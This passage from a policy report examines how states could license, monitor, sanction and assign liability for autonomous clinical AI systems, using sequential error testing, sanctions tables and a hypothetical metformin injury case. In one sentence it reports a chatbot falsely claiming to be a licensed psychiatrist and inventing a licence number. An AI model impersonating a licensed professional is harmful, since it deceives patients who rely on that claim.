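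Recalls can be slow to finish. When Lee and colleagues ended their study, 108 of the 182 events were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall means that the agency hasn't closed the case, but the faulty version may no longer be in use. The study excluded software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so it may have missed many faults that companies fixed quietly.

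Reports of individual incidents can also miss harm, because somebody has to connect the harm with the device. Suppose the blood-pressure system raises an 80-year-old woman's dose and she faints a week later. The emergency department treats her for a fall, and the staff may not know that software changed her dose. Even if somebody reports the fall, the regulator can't calculate a rate without knowing how many people use the product, so it can't tell whether twenty reports mean that the product is dangerous or just widely used.

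### How many patients does it take to notice?

A regulator can have clinicians review a random sample of the system's decisions instead of waiting for reports. Suppose the licence allows serious errors in 1% of decisions, and an update raises the rate to 2%. Reviewers could detect the change with a sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They would update a running score after every case.

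Each case changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at a 2% error rate than at 1%. An error adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693. A correct decision adds ln(0.98/0.99), or about −0.0102, so 68 correct decisions cancel one error. If the regulator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real rise, the alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and the system passes when the score reaches −2.94. Five errors in quick succession are enough for an alarm.

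When the true rate is 2%, the score rises by an average of 0.0039 per case. It ends at 2.94 in 95% of tests and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final score is 2.65. A test therefore takes about 680 reviewed cases on average (2.65 ÷ 0.0039).

If clinicians review one decision in 100, the system will have made 68,000 decisions by then, with 680 more serious errors than the licence allows. At one decision per patient, that is 68,000 patients. The table shows the effect of reviewing different shares of decisions, for a service that makes 10,000 decisions a month.

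| Share reviewed | Decisions before the alarm | Extra serious errors | Time to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68,000 | 680 | Nearly 7 months |
| 5% | 13,600 | 136 | 6 weeks |
| 10% | 6,800 | 68 | 3 weeks |
| 100% | 680 | 7 | 2 days |

Doctronic's agreement with Utah sets the final sample at 5–10%, which looks much better than 1% on this measure. A yearly retest would be far too slow by itself. If the rate of serious errors doubled just after one test, the service would make 120,000 decisions, including 1,200 extra serious errors, before the next one.

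The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, a system with a true rate of 2% will appear to have the accepted rate of 1%, and the test will usually clear it. The regulator could allow for this by testing whether the rate of errors reviewers notice has risen from 0.5% to 1%, but that test would need about 1,360 cases.

The original test detects large failures much sooner, after about 50 reviewed cases if the rate jumps to 10%. Rare errors are harder to detect. Reviewers would need nearly 69,000 cases to detect a rise from one serious error in 10,000 decisions to two, and at a 1% sample this service would take 57 years to supply them. For dangers that rare, the regulator would have to look at other data, such as abnormal blood tests and emergency visits soon after a dose change.

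An alarm can also be false. When the error rate is still 1%, each test takes about 850 cases to finish, and one test in 20 ends in a false alarm. A hospital that reviewed all 10,000 decisions a month would get a false alarm about every seven weeks. That rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to an investigation and temporary extra checks, but not if it shuts the service down.

Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI to help decide whether to authorise treatments in six states, shows the value of keeping records of human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recounts how the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained some of those records through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare officials sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors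 without telling the public. The problems included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

### A federal rule that asks vendors for less

Hospitals will soon have less information for monitoring these tools. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. These include who funded its development, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. A rule known as HTI-5 will remove both duties on 28 December 2026.

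*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, presents the rule as a way to reduce burdens on developers. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office also argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed removing the disclosures. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, which seems a fair reply to the argument about clinicians.

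A hospital can still demand the same facts in its contract, though a small one may lack the bargaining power. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device rules, so no federal agency will routinely ask developers how these tools are performing. A state could make the 31 disclosures a condition of a licence. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's draft law would require hospitals to obtain the information before they deploy a tool.

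### Finding the cause

Some patients will come to harm whatever the system does, which makes it hard to detect the harm a faulty system causes. Suppose that in an ordinary month 50 of the blood-pressure system's 10,000 patients go to hospital after a fall. A bad update that causes ten more would bring the total to 60, but chance alone would produce a total at least that high in roughly one month in eleven. Medical boards have the same trouble with doctors. In *The limits of medical boards* (Ries, 2026), the physician Peter Kowey observes that it is often hard to tell incompetence from proper care that ended badly.

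A staged release makes the comparison easier. If the company gives an update to a random half of its patients first, the two halves face the same weather, flu season and hospital policies. If the updated half then has a higher rate of falls, the update is the likely cause.

To examine a single case, investigators need a log of the patient's data, the conversation, the version of every component and the decision. They can then rerun the case, changing one thing at a time, for example by restoring the old base model or the old instructions, or by correcting the unit of a laboratory result. They should repeat each run many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the wrong dose appears in 30 of 100 runs with the new base model and in none with the old one, the change of model is probably the cause.

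This works only if the old version still exists. The Cicero Institute's act requires a company to keep each version for two years, apart from components it cannot access. It also requires insurance that continues after a company closes, for one year longer than patients have to sue for malpractice. In a state with a three-year limit, the insurance would last four years, but the evidence could be gone after two. Storing versions for longer would cost little, at least for the components the company controls.

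A regulator does not need to know why a system is failing before it acts, though deciding who should pay takes more proof. For example, evidence that errors have doubled since an update is enough to stop the update, even if nobody yet knows whether the fault lies in the model or the laboratory feed.

### When does an update need a new test?

Unlike a doctor's change of mind about a drug, a software update can alter the treatment of every patient on the same day. Yet a full new application for every change would be unworkable, and it would also delay repairs. A sensible licence would match the test to the change:

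- A new colour scheme or billing function needs only an entry in the log, provided it cannot affect a clinical decision.
- New instructions to the model need a rerun of the simulated cases that the system passed to get its licence.
- A new version of the base model needs those cases, a silent run on current patients and a further period of supervised deployment.
- A new drug or patient group widens the scope, so the company has to apply for it separately.

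Companies could release some repairs at once and test them afterwards. A change that only makes the system refuse more cases is usually safe to release this way, as long as clinicians can handle the extra patients. For example, if a fault affects people with kidney disease, the company should be free to stop the system from treating them immediately.

The company can also reduce the work of retesting by running the old and new versions on the same 3,000 recent cases. If they choose the same action in 98% of them, clinicians need to read only the other 60. The comparison will show whether the new version is worse, but it won't reveal errors that both versions make.

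Replaying old transcripts works less well for testing conversations. A new version may ask different questions, and the transcript doesn't contain the patient's answers to them. If the old version asked about painkillers and the new one doesn't, the replay will hide the omission, because the transcript already includes the patient's remark about ibuprofen. The company would have to test the new version with simulated patients and then with real ones under supervision.

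The base model sometimes changes without the company knowing. The company can check for this by running the same few hundred cases every night. If the answers shift by more than their normal variation, the company should treat the model as new until it learns otherwise.

The maker of a base model may also retire it, forcing the medical company to move to another version by a date it didn't choose. If the licence requires 3,000 supervised cases after such a move, at five minutes each, the review takes two full-time clinicians about 18 working days, on top of the simulated cases and any repairs. Two weeks' notice would therefore be too short, but three months would probably be enough. A regulator could require a contract with a minimum notice period, or a second base model that has already passed the tests. A company that runs an openly downloadable model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely,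 but may have to find and fix its faults without the maker's help.

### Sanctions short of revocation

Medical boards can reprimand a doctor, order extra training, impose probation or act against the licence. The Federation of State Medical Boards says they can also suspend a licence before the investigation ends if patients face immediate harm.

The AI proposals borrow most of this range of sanctions. Bressman and colleagues would add required patches and guardrails, as Penn LDI's table shows. Neither they nor the Cicero Institute specifies which faults would lead to which sanctions, so the scheme below is only one possibility.

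| Sanction | Suitable grounds | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Errors cluster in one drug or group of patients | Takes effect at once; company can contest it afterwards |
| Restored supervision | Error rate is too high and the cause is unknown | Takes effect after an alarm; regulator reviews it within weeks |
| Return to an earlier version | Errors began with an update | Takes effect at once; company can show that the old version is worse |
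| Probation | Late reports, missing logs or repeated small breaches | Notice and a chance to reply first |
| Suspension | Serious harm is likely to continue and a lesser step won't stop it | At once in an emergency, with a prompt hearing |
| Revocation | Hidden harm, false data or a fault the company cannot repair | Full hearing and written findings first, then appeal to a court |

Some of the lighter sanctions work only under certain conditions. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and each takes three minutes to review, restoring supervision requires three or four full-time reviewers. A company that has let its reviewers go can't comply, and for its patients the order amounts to a suspension. The licence could require the company to keep enough clinicians on call. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version still runs and the fault came from the software. If the hospital's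 laboratory changed its units, the old version will misread the results too.

Under the Cicero act, even a suspension for drift (performance that worsens after release) requires written findings based on substantial evidence. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but the act does not explicitly provide for emergency suspension. The state would have to rely on its general law of administrative procedure, and a company could ask a court to let its service continue during the appeal.

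Utah's sandbox agreements can give a company time to fix a violation before any penalty, or reduce the fine. This is reasonable for a late report, but a company whose software is raising the wrong doses should stop the software before discussing the fine.

### Switching the system off in one hospital

A hospital can usually act sooner than a state. Under Bressman and colleagues' scheme, its AI committee could withdraw a privilege or deactivate a model when results fell below a set threshold. The hospital only has to decide that it no longer wants the product used to treat its own patients, without proving that the product is unsafe everywhere. A nurse on night duty should also know how to turn it off.

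When one hospital deactivates a clinical AI system, other hospitals would need to know. A hospital may prefer not to report one of its doctors, and the record of the National Practitioner Data Bank suggests that many don't. Software can get around this reluctance by automatically notifying the regulator when a hospital deactivates it. Hospitals also turn products off to save money or during maintenance, so someone would have to add the reason to the notice.

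States would also need to tell each other when they suspend or revoke a licence. The Federation of State Medical Boards notifies a board within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of its doctors. Under the Cicero act, a second state checks a company's standing when the company applies there, but the act doesn't require that state to respond if the first one later suspends the licence. The same version of the software may be running in both states, so an alert about it is more urgent than one about a doctor.

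### The patients left behind

Suspending an AI system can remove care from all its patients at once, wherever they live, whereas a doctor's suspension may affect one or two thousand patients, and colleagues can often see the most urgent of them. A state that licensed the blood-pressure system because it lacked clinicians would not have enough spare clinicians to see all 10,000 of the system's patients. If each needed a 15-minute appointment, the visits would take 2,500 hours, a month's work for 17 full-time clinicians.

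The regulator may therefore hesitate, perhaps with good reason. An error rate of 2% is bad, but untreated high blood pressure also causes strokes. The company has an incentive to make this argument, which becomes stronger as the company grows. A state could limit the problem by capping the company's patient numbers according to how many patients local clinicians could take on.

Most patients won't need an appointment that week. Someone whose blood pressure has been stable for months can usually stay on the same dose for a while, provided the prescription doesn't run out. The urgent cases are people whose dose has just changed, who have an abnormal test result, or who reported a new symptom. If they make up 5% of the total, 500 patients need 125 hours of appointments, less than a month's work for one clinician. The state could bar the system from changing doses but let it keep sending reminders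 while clinicians see the urgent cases.

The Cicero act requires every applicant to have an approved wind-down plan in case it becomes insolvent, has its licence revoked or leaves the market. The company must name a successor, such as a state repository, to hold its data, and transfer all patient records within 72 hours in a format that other systems can read. It must also set aside enough money for the transfer. If the company doesn't start the plan, the state can seize its bond and carry out the plan.

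These rules are useful, but they mostly concern data and money. They don't require any clinician to accept the patients, and a repository can't renew a prescription. The minimum bond is $50,000, although the state can set it higher, and it also has to cover other claims. At $150 an hour for a clinician's time, $50,000 would pay for about 1,300 short appointments.

A better plan would name the clinics that had agreed to take urgent patients and would let a physician extend existing prescriptions for a month or two. It would also include an up-to-date list of which patients needed attention first, stored where the company's failure could not affect it. The state could test the plan once a year by switching the system off for a day in one county and counting how many urgent patients a clinician reached.

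## Who can be held to account when a licensed AI system harms a patient?

Suspending a faulty system protects future patients but does little for a patient it has already harmed. That patient may want an explanation, compensation, and some assurance that anyone who was careless will be held to account. A doctor who harms a patient personally owes most of this. With a licensed AI system, the obligation could fall on the company that built it, the hospital that installed it or the clinician who approved its output, and each can blame the other two.

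In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old woman has taken metformin for type 2 diabetes for years. The kidneys clear metformin, and if they filter too slowly, the drug can accumulate and contribute to lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Its US label therefore rules it out for anyone whose estimated filtration rate is below 30. In March a kidney clinic measured the woman's rate at 24. Her hospital imports results only from its own laboratory, so the licensed AI system that renews her prescriptions has no record of the test. When a recent result is missing, the developer's rules require the system to ask the patient. She says her kidneys are fine as far as she knows, and the system renews the drug for 90 days.

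Three weeks later she is in intensive care on dialysis, but she survives. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to $200,000, and a jury values her pain and suffering at $600,000. The case is invented, but the risk is plausible. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI regards renewals as fairly low-risk, but gave abnormal laboratory results as an example of how they can go wrong.

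### What a doctor's accountability does

Professional accountability gives the patient and the medical board someone to question. It also penalizes the doctor for carelessness, commits the doctor to the patient even when an employer objects, compensates injured patients, and stops a dangerous doctor from hurting anyone else. The table shows who could perform each of these functions for an AI system.

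| Job | AI system | Developer | Hospital | Supervising clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Leaves a record to examine | Can explain the design | Can explain the installation | Can explain the approval |
| Deterrence | None | Works if the developer bears the loss | Works if the hospital bears the loss | Works, but may punish what they couldn't control |
| Duty to the patient | Only what its instructions contain | Only what the law imposes | Yes, alongside its finances | Yes, personally |
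| Compensation | None | If solvent or insured | Usually | Through insurance |
| Preventing more harm | Stops when someone switches it off | Can repair every copy | Can switch it off locally | Can stop the cases they review |

If a doctor had renewed the metformin, the board could ask why they had not checked the woman's kidneys. The doctor might have been covering for two colleagues, or have assumed the kidney clinic would stop the drug. The reasons a language model gives are less reliable, so an investigator would learn more from the people who made decisions about the system. Someone at the developer decided that the system could accept a patient's word in place of a blood test, and someone at the hospital decided to import only the hospital's own results. Both can explain their decisions if the investigator can identify them.

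Software is in one respect easier to investigate than a doctor, who may remember the case badly and cannot repeat the decision under the original conditions. An investigator can rerun the conversation with the missing result of 24 added, to see whether the system would then have refused the renewal. The investigator can also search the logs for every other patient whose renewal depended on the same question, whereas no board can search a doctor's habits this way.

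All this depends on someone keeping the records and sharing them. Public Citizen (2026) warned Utah's AI office that patients may struggle to get enough records to learn what happened or who is legally responsible. It wants every AI-assisted encounter to leave a record of the information the system used, its recommendation and the clinician's response. Even with a perfect record, a rerun can only identify the cause, and someone still has to judge whether the developer or the hospital should have foreseen the problem.

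Deterrence is harder to replace. A doctor who ignores kidney tests risks a lawsuit, a public sanction and, in the worst case, the end of their career. That threat is limited, since serious discipline is rare and insurers pay nearly all the damages, but penalties can't deter software. Revoking the software's licence still protects patients, because it can no longer treat them. Revocation makes people more careful only if someone who controls the software loses something as a result.

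Suppose that importing outside laboratory results would cost the developer $400,000 a year and prevent four injuries like the woman's. Together those injuries cost $3.2 million, so the connection is worth building. But if only one injured patient in ten sues and wins, the developer expects to pay $320,000 and saves money by not fixing the fault. The true proportion may be lower. In a 1991 study of New York hospitals, Russell Localio and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed a malpractice claim. With software, more of them could file, because a lawyer can use the logs that explain one injury to find all the others.

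Losing a licence may also put a start-up with one product out of business, but it might hardly affect a large technology company. Either way, the people who wrote the kidney rule don't lose the right to work, as a doctor can. The law can sometimes punish individuals, though. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rodents in a warehouse even though he had delegated its cleaning to others. The court held that federal food and drug law can punish an executive who had the power to prevent a violation and did not. The same statute covers medical devices, so a prosecutor could try using it against the head of an AI company.

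The doctor's duty to the patient is perhaps the hardest part of medical licensing to copy. If a clinic's managers want more renewals approved, a doctor can refuse, and could lose their licence for giving in. A developer writes its model's instructions and can change them if the model refuses too often.

The Cicero Institute's act tries to put the duty to patients on the company. A licensed company whose system acts on patients must serve only their best clinical interest and may not show advertisements during treatment. The state may audit the company's referrals and prescriptions, and can presume unlawful steering if the company recommends its own affiliates far more often than the regional average. That check should work better on software than on a doctor, who may see too few patients for the statistics to be reliable. But a company satisfies the duty if it clearly discloses its financial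 link to an affiliate, even if a human doctor might reasonably have recommended someone else.

Azra Bihorac objects in Nonalgorithmic that such a duty would still belong to a company and its software, and that a sick person needs to trust someone who also knows what it is like to be ill and face death. This objection is serious for an AI system that tells people they have cancer, but less so for one that renews metformin prescriptions, since many patients already get those renewals without speaking to anyone.

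Compensation transfers more easily to AI systems, since the patient needs only a defendant who can pay. Software also makes it easier to prevent further harm, because the developer can correct the kidney rule for every patient overnight, provided the correction is right. A board that sends a doctor for retraining has to hope it works.

### Can a company practise medicine?

Many states have long tried to protect the doctor's duty by barring ordinary companies from practising medicine or employing doctors to do it. Lawyers call this the corporate practice of medicine doctrine. Its defenders argue that a company cannot sit an examination, and that a doctor who works for investors has divided loyalties. States usually make exceptions for hospitals and for professional corporations owned by doctors. Investors often get around the rule by having a cooperative doctor own the practice while their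 company manages it for a fee. Oregon restricted this arrangement in 2025.

A company that treats patients with its own software does more or less what the doctrine forbids. The Cicero act therefore waives the doctrine, but only to the extent needed for a company to hold the AI licence and bill for the service. The company still may not control a human clinician's independent judgement.

That limit protects very little when no human clinician is making the decision. If the AI company's sales team complains that the system sends too many renewals to doctors, an engineer can change a threshold so that it sends fewer. A manager in a medical practice would have to persuade the doctors to approve more.

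The act requires a physician to serve as medical director and oversee safety rules and the handover of difficult cases, but taking the post does not by itself make the director professionally liable for the system's output. No other licensing board may discipline anyone in a way that restricts lawful participation in the company's services, although boards keep their power over a doctor's independent conduct. A director who knowingly approved a dangerous kidney rule might therefore still be held to account, but one who never looked at the rule would have a good defence.

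A state could make the director's role more useful by requiring their signature on every change to a clinical rule, letting them stop the service, and forbidding the company to dismiss them for stopping it. The director would then be answerable for the rules, which one person can realistically check, but not for each of 10,000 renewals a month. Some doctors would refuse the job on those terms, and their refusal might alert the state to problems with the product.

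### Is anyone to blame?

In the metformin case, it is fairly easy to find people who made poor decisions. Suppose instead that everyone had been careful. The developer had tested the system on 5,000 cases with missing kidney results, and it had sent every one to a clinician. The hospital had imported every record it could get. Then a patient described her last blood test in an unusual way, the model entered an old result as a new one, and the system renewed the drug.

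Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be morally responsible for an error like this. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. Neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict and control a machine that learns from experience and changes its own rules. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm they cause. Most clinical models do not learn between updates, but much of the argument still applies to them because their makers can't predict every answer they will give.

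Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that decides to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers had warned the army that it might attack the wrong targets, the commanding officer could not control its choice, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, so he concluded that using the weapon would be wrong.

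One reply is that society can assign the responsibility in advance. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare autonomous weapons with other engineered products. Society decides how reliable a bridge must be and holds engineers to that standard. If a bridge fails despite meeting the standard, there may be nobody to blame, in which case nobody has escaped blame they deserved.

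Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose that a person of high standing could volunteer beforehand to accept blame for whatever the machine does. A medical director could sign such a promise, which would at least give one person a strong motive to check the system. But if the director did everything right and the system still failed, punishing them would look more like a ritual than justice. John Danaher (2016) similarly warned that people who want to see a wrongdoer punished may settle for a scapegoat.

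The bridge comparison fits medicine well, because doctors also cause injuries for which nobody is to blame. A patient may have a severe reaction to a drug that any good doctor would have prescribed. A state that licenses an AI system while tolerating one serious error in 10,000 decisions is accepting that some patients will be harmed and have nobody to blame. That seems defensible only if somebody compensates them. The law can arrange this, since it already makes employers pay for their employees' negligence even when the employers are not at fault. The responsibility gap therefore need not prevent compensation, though it remains a real problem for assigning blame.

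### What the courts do now

Under current law, the woman would probably sue everyone involved. She could bring a malpractice claim against any clinician who approved the renewal, and negligence or product claims against the hospital and the developer. Makers of prescription drugs and devices often have a good defence if they warned the doctor properly, because their duty is usually to warn the doctor rather than the patient.

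Software companies can use their contracts in a similar way. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The developer of an autonomous system could not make that argument, because no doctor would make the final decision.

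Federal authorisation can also affect whether a patient can sue. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state injury claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. Devices with 510(k) clearance generally lack that protection. A patient might therefore have a better chance of suing over a system that the FDA reviewed less strictly.

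Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly holding companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. States can also act without waiting for an injured patient to sue. Pennsylvania brought an enforcement action against Character.AI for the unauthorised practice of medicine after a chatbot falsely claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*. But the State of Utah's slides for its medical board still list liability among the unsettled questions. Derek Angus, who led the *JAMA* report on AI in health care, expects legal disputes over who is responsible when AI fails, according to Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* (2025).

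### The metformin case under four rules

Bressman and colleagues would shift liability as the system gained independence, according to the table in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* The supervising clinician and the institution are liable while the licence is restricted or the task is high-risk. Developers become liable when the system works more independently on lower-risk tasks. Under this scheme, the woman would sue the developer if nobody had reviewed the renewal.

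Suppose instead that a doctor approved it after spending a minute on a summary that read "no kidney problems reported". The doctor and the hospital would be liable, even though the developer wrote the misleading summary. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. The rule also gives a developer a reason to keep a hurried reviewer in place for as long as possible.

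**Utah's draft law** of November 2026 goes further for systems that act before a clinician reviews the decision. Nonalgorithmic explains that anyone who controls such a system would count as a health care provider and could be sued for malpractice as one. Controllers include the developer and anyone else with the power, on paper or in practice, to install the system, change its settings, restrict it or switch it off. The patient could recover full damages from any one of them. This would be a significant exception in Utah, where each defendant normally pays only for its own share of the fault.

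The woman could sue the developer and probably the hospital, which configured the laboratory connection. The definition might also cover the maker of the base model, if that company can disable the product by cutting off access. That would give patients another solvent defendant, but it might also lead makers of general models to ban medical uses. Provider status could benefit the companies too, because Utah caps pain-and-suffering awards in malpractice cases at $450,000. Unless the final law excludes the cap, the woman might receive $650,000 instead of $800,000.

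The reviewing doctor would have some protection. The draft presumes that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The woman could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable doctor would have caught the error, for example by looking for an actual test result. The presumption doesn't protect the hospital or the developer. If the doctor had only a minute for the review, it might not count as meaningful, and the stricter rule for controllers would then apply. The draft also stops a sandbox agreement from waiving malpractice liability.

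The AMA's liability brief, published on 29 October 2026, would divide accountability according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent the harm (Nonalgorithmic). The developer would answer for accepting the patient's word in place of a test, and the hospital for the incomplete laboratory data. The doctor would answer only for judgement they could meaningfully exercise, which was limited because they had only a minute with a misleading summary. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

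This rule matches blame to fault better than the others, but someone has to work out each party's share, and an injured patient is in a poor position to do so. Contracts can also override that division. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses, so the hospital might end up paying the developer's share as well as its own.

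In November the AMA called for laws protecting physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended, Bettelheim reports. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product. The second demand is reasonable, since a doctor who can't refuse a tool shouldn't carry its risks. The first needs care, because a reviewing physician with complete protection has less reason to open the laboratory results, and hospitals would like developers to do the monitoring.

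**The Cicero act** makes clear that the woman can sue the licensed company. When the company treats a patient who reasonably relies on it, the two have a provider–patient relationship, and the company takes on a professional duty and civil liability. It must meet the standard of a reasonable and prudent human provider in the same specialty. Such a provider would have wanted a kidney test before renewing metformin, so the woman has a good case.

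But the act caps non-economic damages, which include pain and suffering, for a company in its provisional period that has substantially complied with the act and its consent rules. Each state would choose the amount. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct, and economic losses have no cap. With a cap of $250,000, the woman would be owed $450,000. The institute defends the cap as a way to bring companies into the market. The cap also means that patients who accept the least-tested systems can recover the least. It particularly limits what retired people can recover, because they have little lost income to claim.

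The next table covers a hypothetical case in which nobody reviewed the renewal, a jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the hospital, and the developer has only $300,000 left after paying other patients.

| Rule | What the woman is owed | What she collects |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | $800,000 from the developer | $300,000 |
| Utah's draft, with no cap | $800,000 from any controller | $800,000, if the hospital counts as one |
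| AMA, if each party pays only its share | $480,000 from the developer and $320,000 from the hospital | $620,000 |
| Cicero act, with a $250,000 cap | $450,000 from the licensed company | $300,000, plus anything from its bond |

The patient might also bring an ordinary negligence claim against the hospital under the Bressman or Cicero rule, but she would have to prove it separately. Utah's rule is the best for her because the defendants argue over their shares after she has been paid. The rule may be hard on a small hospital that made a minor mistake and bought the product from a company with no assets. That hospital would have a strong reason to check the company's insurance before signing the contract.

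### How jurors might decide

Under Utah's draft, a jury would often have to decide whether a reasonable doctor would have caught the error. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University have tested how AI affects such judgements in two sets of experiments, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. In the first, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 652 adults read about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing a brain bleed.

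| What the participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI had flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. People judged the radiologist more harshly when they knew that AI had caught the bleed, but also telling them the AI's false-alarm rate more than cancelled this effect, presumably because it gave the radiologist a plausible reason to ignore the flag. A doctor's lawyer would therefore want to present that rate as evidence, and a hospital that never measured it could leave its doctors without that defence.

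The second study, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, varied how the radiologist worked. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag. A hospital could protect its reviewers by having them record their own decision before seeing the AI's output, though this doubles part of the work.

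In both studies, the AI system was right and the doctor was wrong. In the metformin case, the doctor agreed with a system that was wrong. Jurors might be more forgiving of that, or might ask why the doctor was there at all. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Still, a reviewer who knows these numbers will be nervous about overruling the system. That should reduce wrong overrides, but also the correct ones that the review is meant to produce.

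### Who insures the software?

A right to damages is worth little against a company that cannot pay, so most of the proposals rely on insurance. The AMA wants the law to require AI companies to carry it, and the Cicero act requires malpractice cover comparable to that of human specialists. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the Doctronic pilot's malpractice cover for AI decisions could influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. It also advises health care providers to assess their own liability risk.

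The Cicero act gives $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total as an example of suitable cover. Those are ordinary limits for one doctor, whose mistakes usually injure one patient at a time. A faulty kidney rule could injure 12 people in a month. If each were owed $800,000, the total would be $9.6 million, and the $3 million limit would cover 31% of it. If the insurer successfully argued that all 12 injuries were one occurrence because they came from one rule, it would pay $1 million, or about 10%. The act also says that cover should take account of the number of patient encounters, and a regulator should give that more weight than the example.

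Insurance could also make the systems safer. An insurer that expects to pay for kidney injuries might refuse to cover a company until it imports outside laboratory results, and could charge less after a year with few claims. But insurers set prices from past claims, and autonomous clinical AI has hardly any, so some may decline to cover it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, so a hospital's existing policies may not cover every claim.

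Full cover could be surprisingly expensive. Suppose a renewal system seriously injures one patient in every 100,000 renewals, at $800,000 each. Compensating all of them would cost $8 per renewal, twice the $4 that Dinsmore reports patients pay in the Utah pilot. The service can charge less than $8 only if it is safer, if injuries cost less, or if most injured patients never claim.

A state that wanted to pay every injured patient could set up a fund. The United States has one for people injured by vaccines, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund. A similar charge on AI decisions would help compensate patients whose injuries were nobody's fault. The charge should be higher for companies whose systems injure more patients, since a flat charge would give a careless developer little reason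 to improve.

### Closing down and starting again

A doctor who loses a licence is still the same person, and their record follows them, but a company can sell its software to a new company, keep the debts and dissolve. Its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. State laws generally let injured people claim against a dissolved company for some years, but usually only up to the value of the assets it had left or had paid out to its owners.

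The buyer of the software doesn't normally inherit the seller's liabilities. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take on those liabilities, if the sale was really a merger, if the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or if the sale was a fraud on creditors. Some states, including California, can also hold a buyer liable for the seller's defective products if the buyer continues the same product line. A patient who relied on these exceptions would face a second lawsuit before collecting anything from the first.

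This has happened in other licensed trades. American regulators use the term "chameleon carriers" for trucking companies that register under a new name to escape fines or an order to stop operating. *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that 18% of new applicants that showed signs of being chameleon carriers had severe crashes between 2005 and 2010, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Software would be easier to relaunch than a trucking firm, because the new company needs no vehicles or drivers.

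The Cicero act's background checks on large owners and senior officials offer limited protection because they cover only criminal records. They would reveal a fraud conviction, but not necessarily that the applicant's last company had lost its AI licence. A state could ask applicants about earlier companies and keep a register that identifies the software as well as its owner. It could also refuse to license purchased software until the buyer accepted the outstanding claims or showed that insurance covered them.

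A company might not even need a new name, because the Cicero act exempts AI that only advises patients with chronic, non-critical conditions. After losing its licence to renew metformin, the developer could relaunch the app, with the faulty kidney rule still in it, to advise patients whether to keep taking the tablets. Patients would then ask a doctor for the prescription. To prevent this, a revocation order would have to cover the clinical task itself, whether the software performs it or only advises on it.

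## Is an AI system better regulated as a product than as a practitioner?

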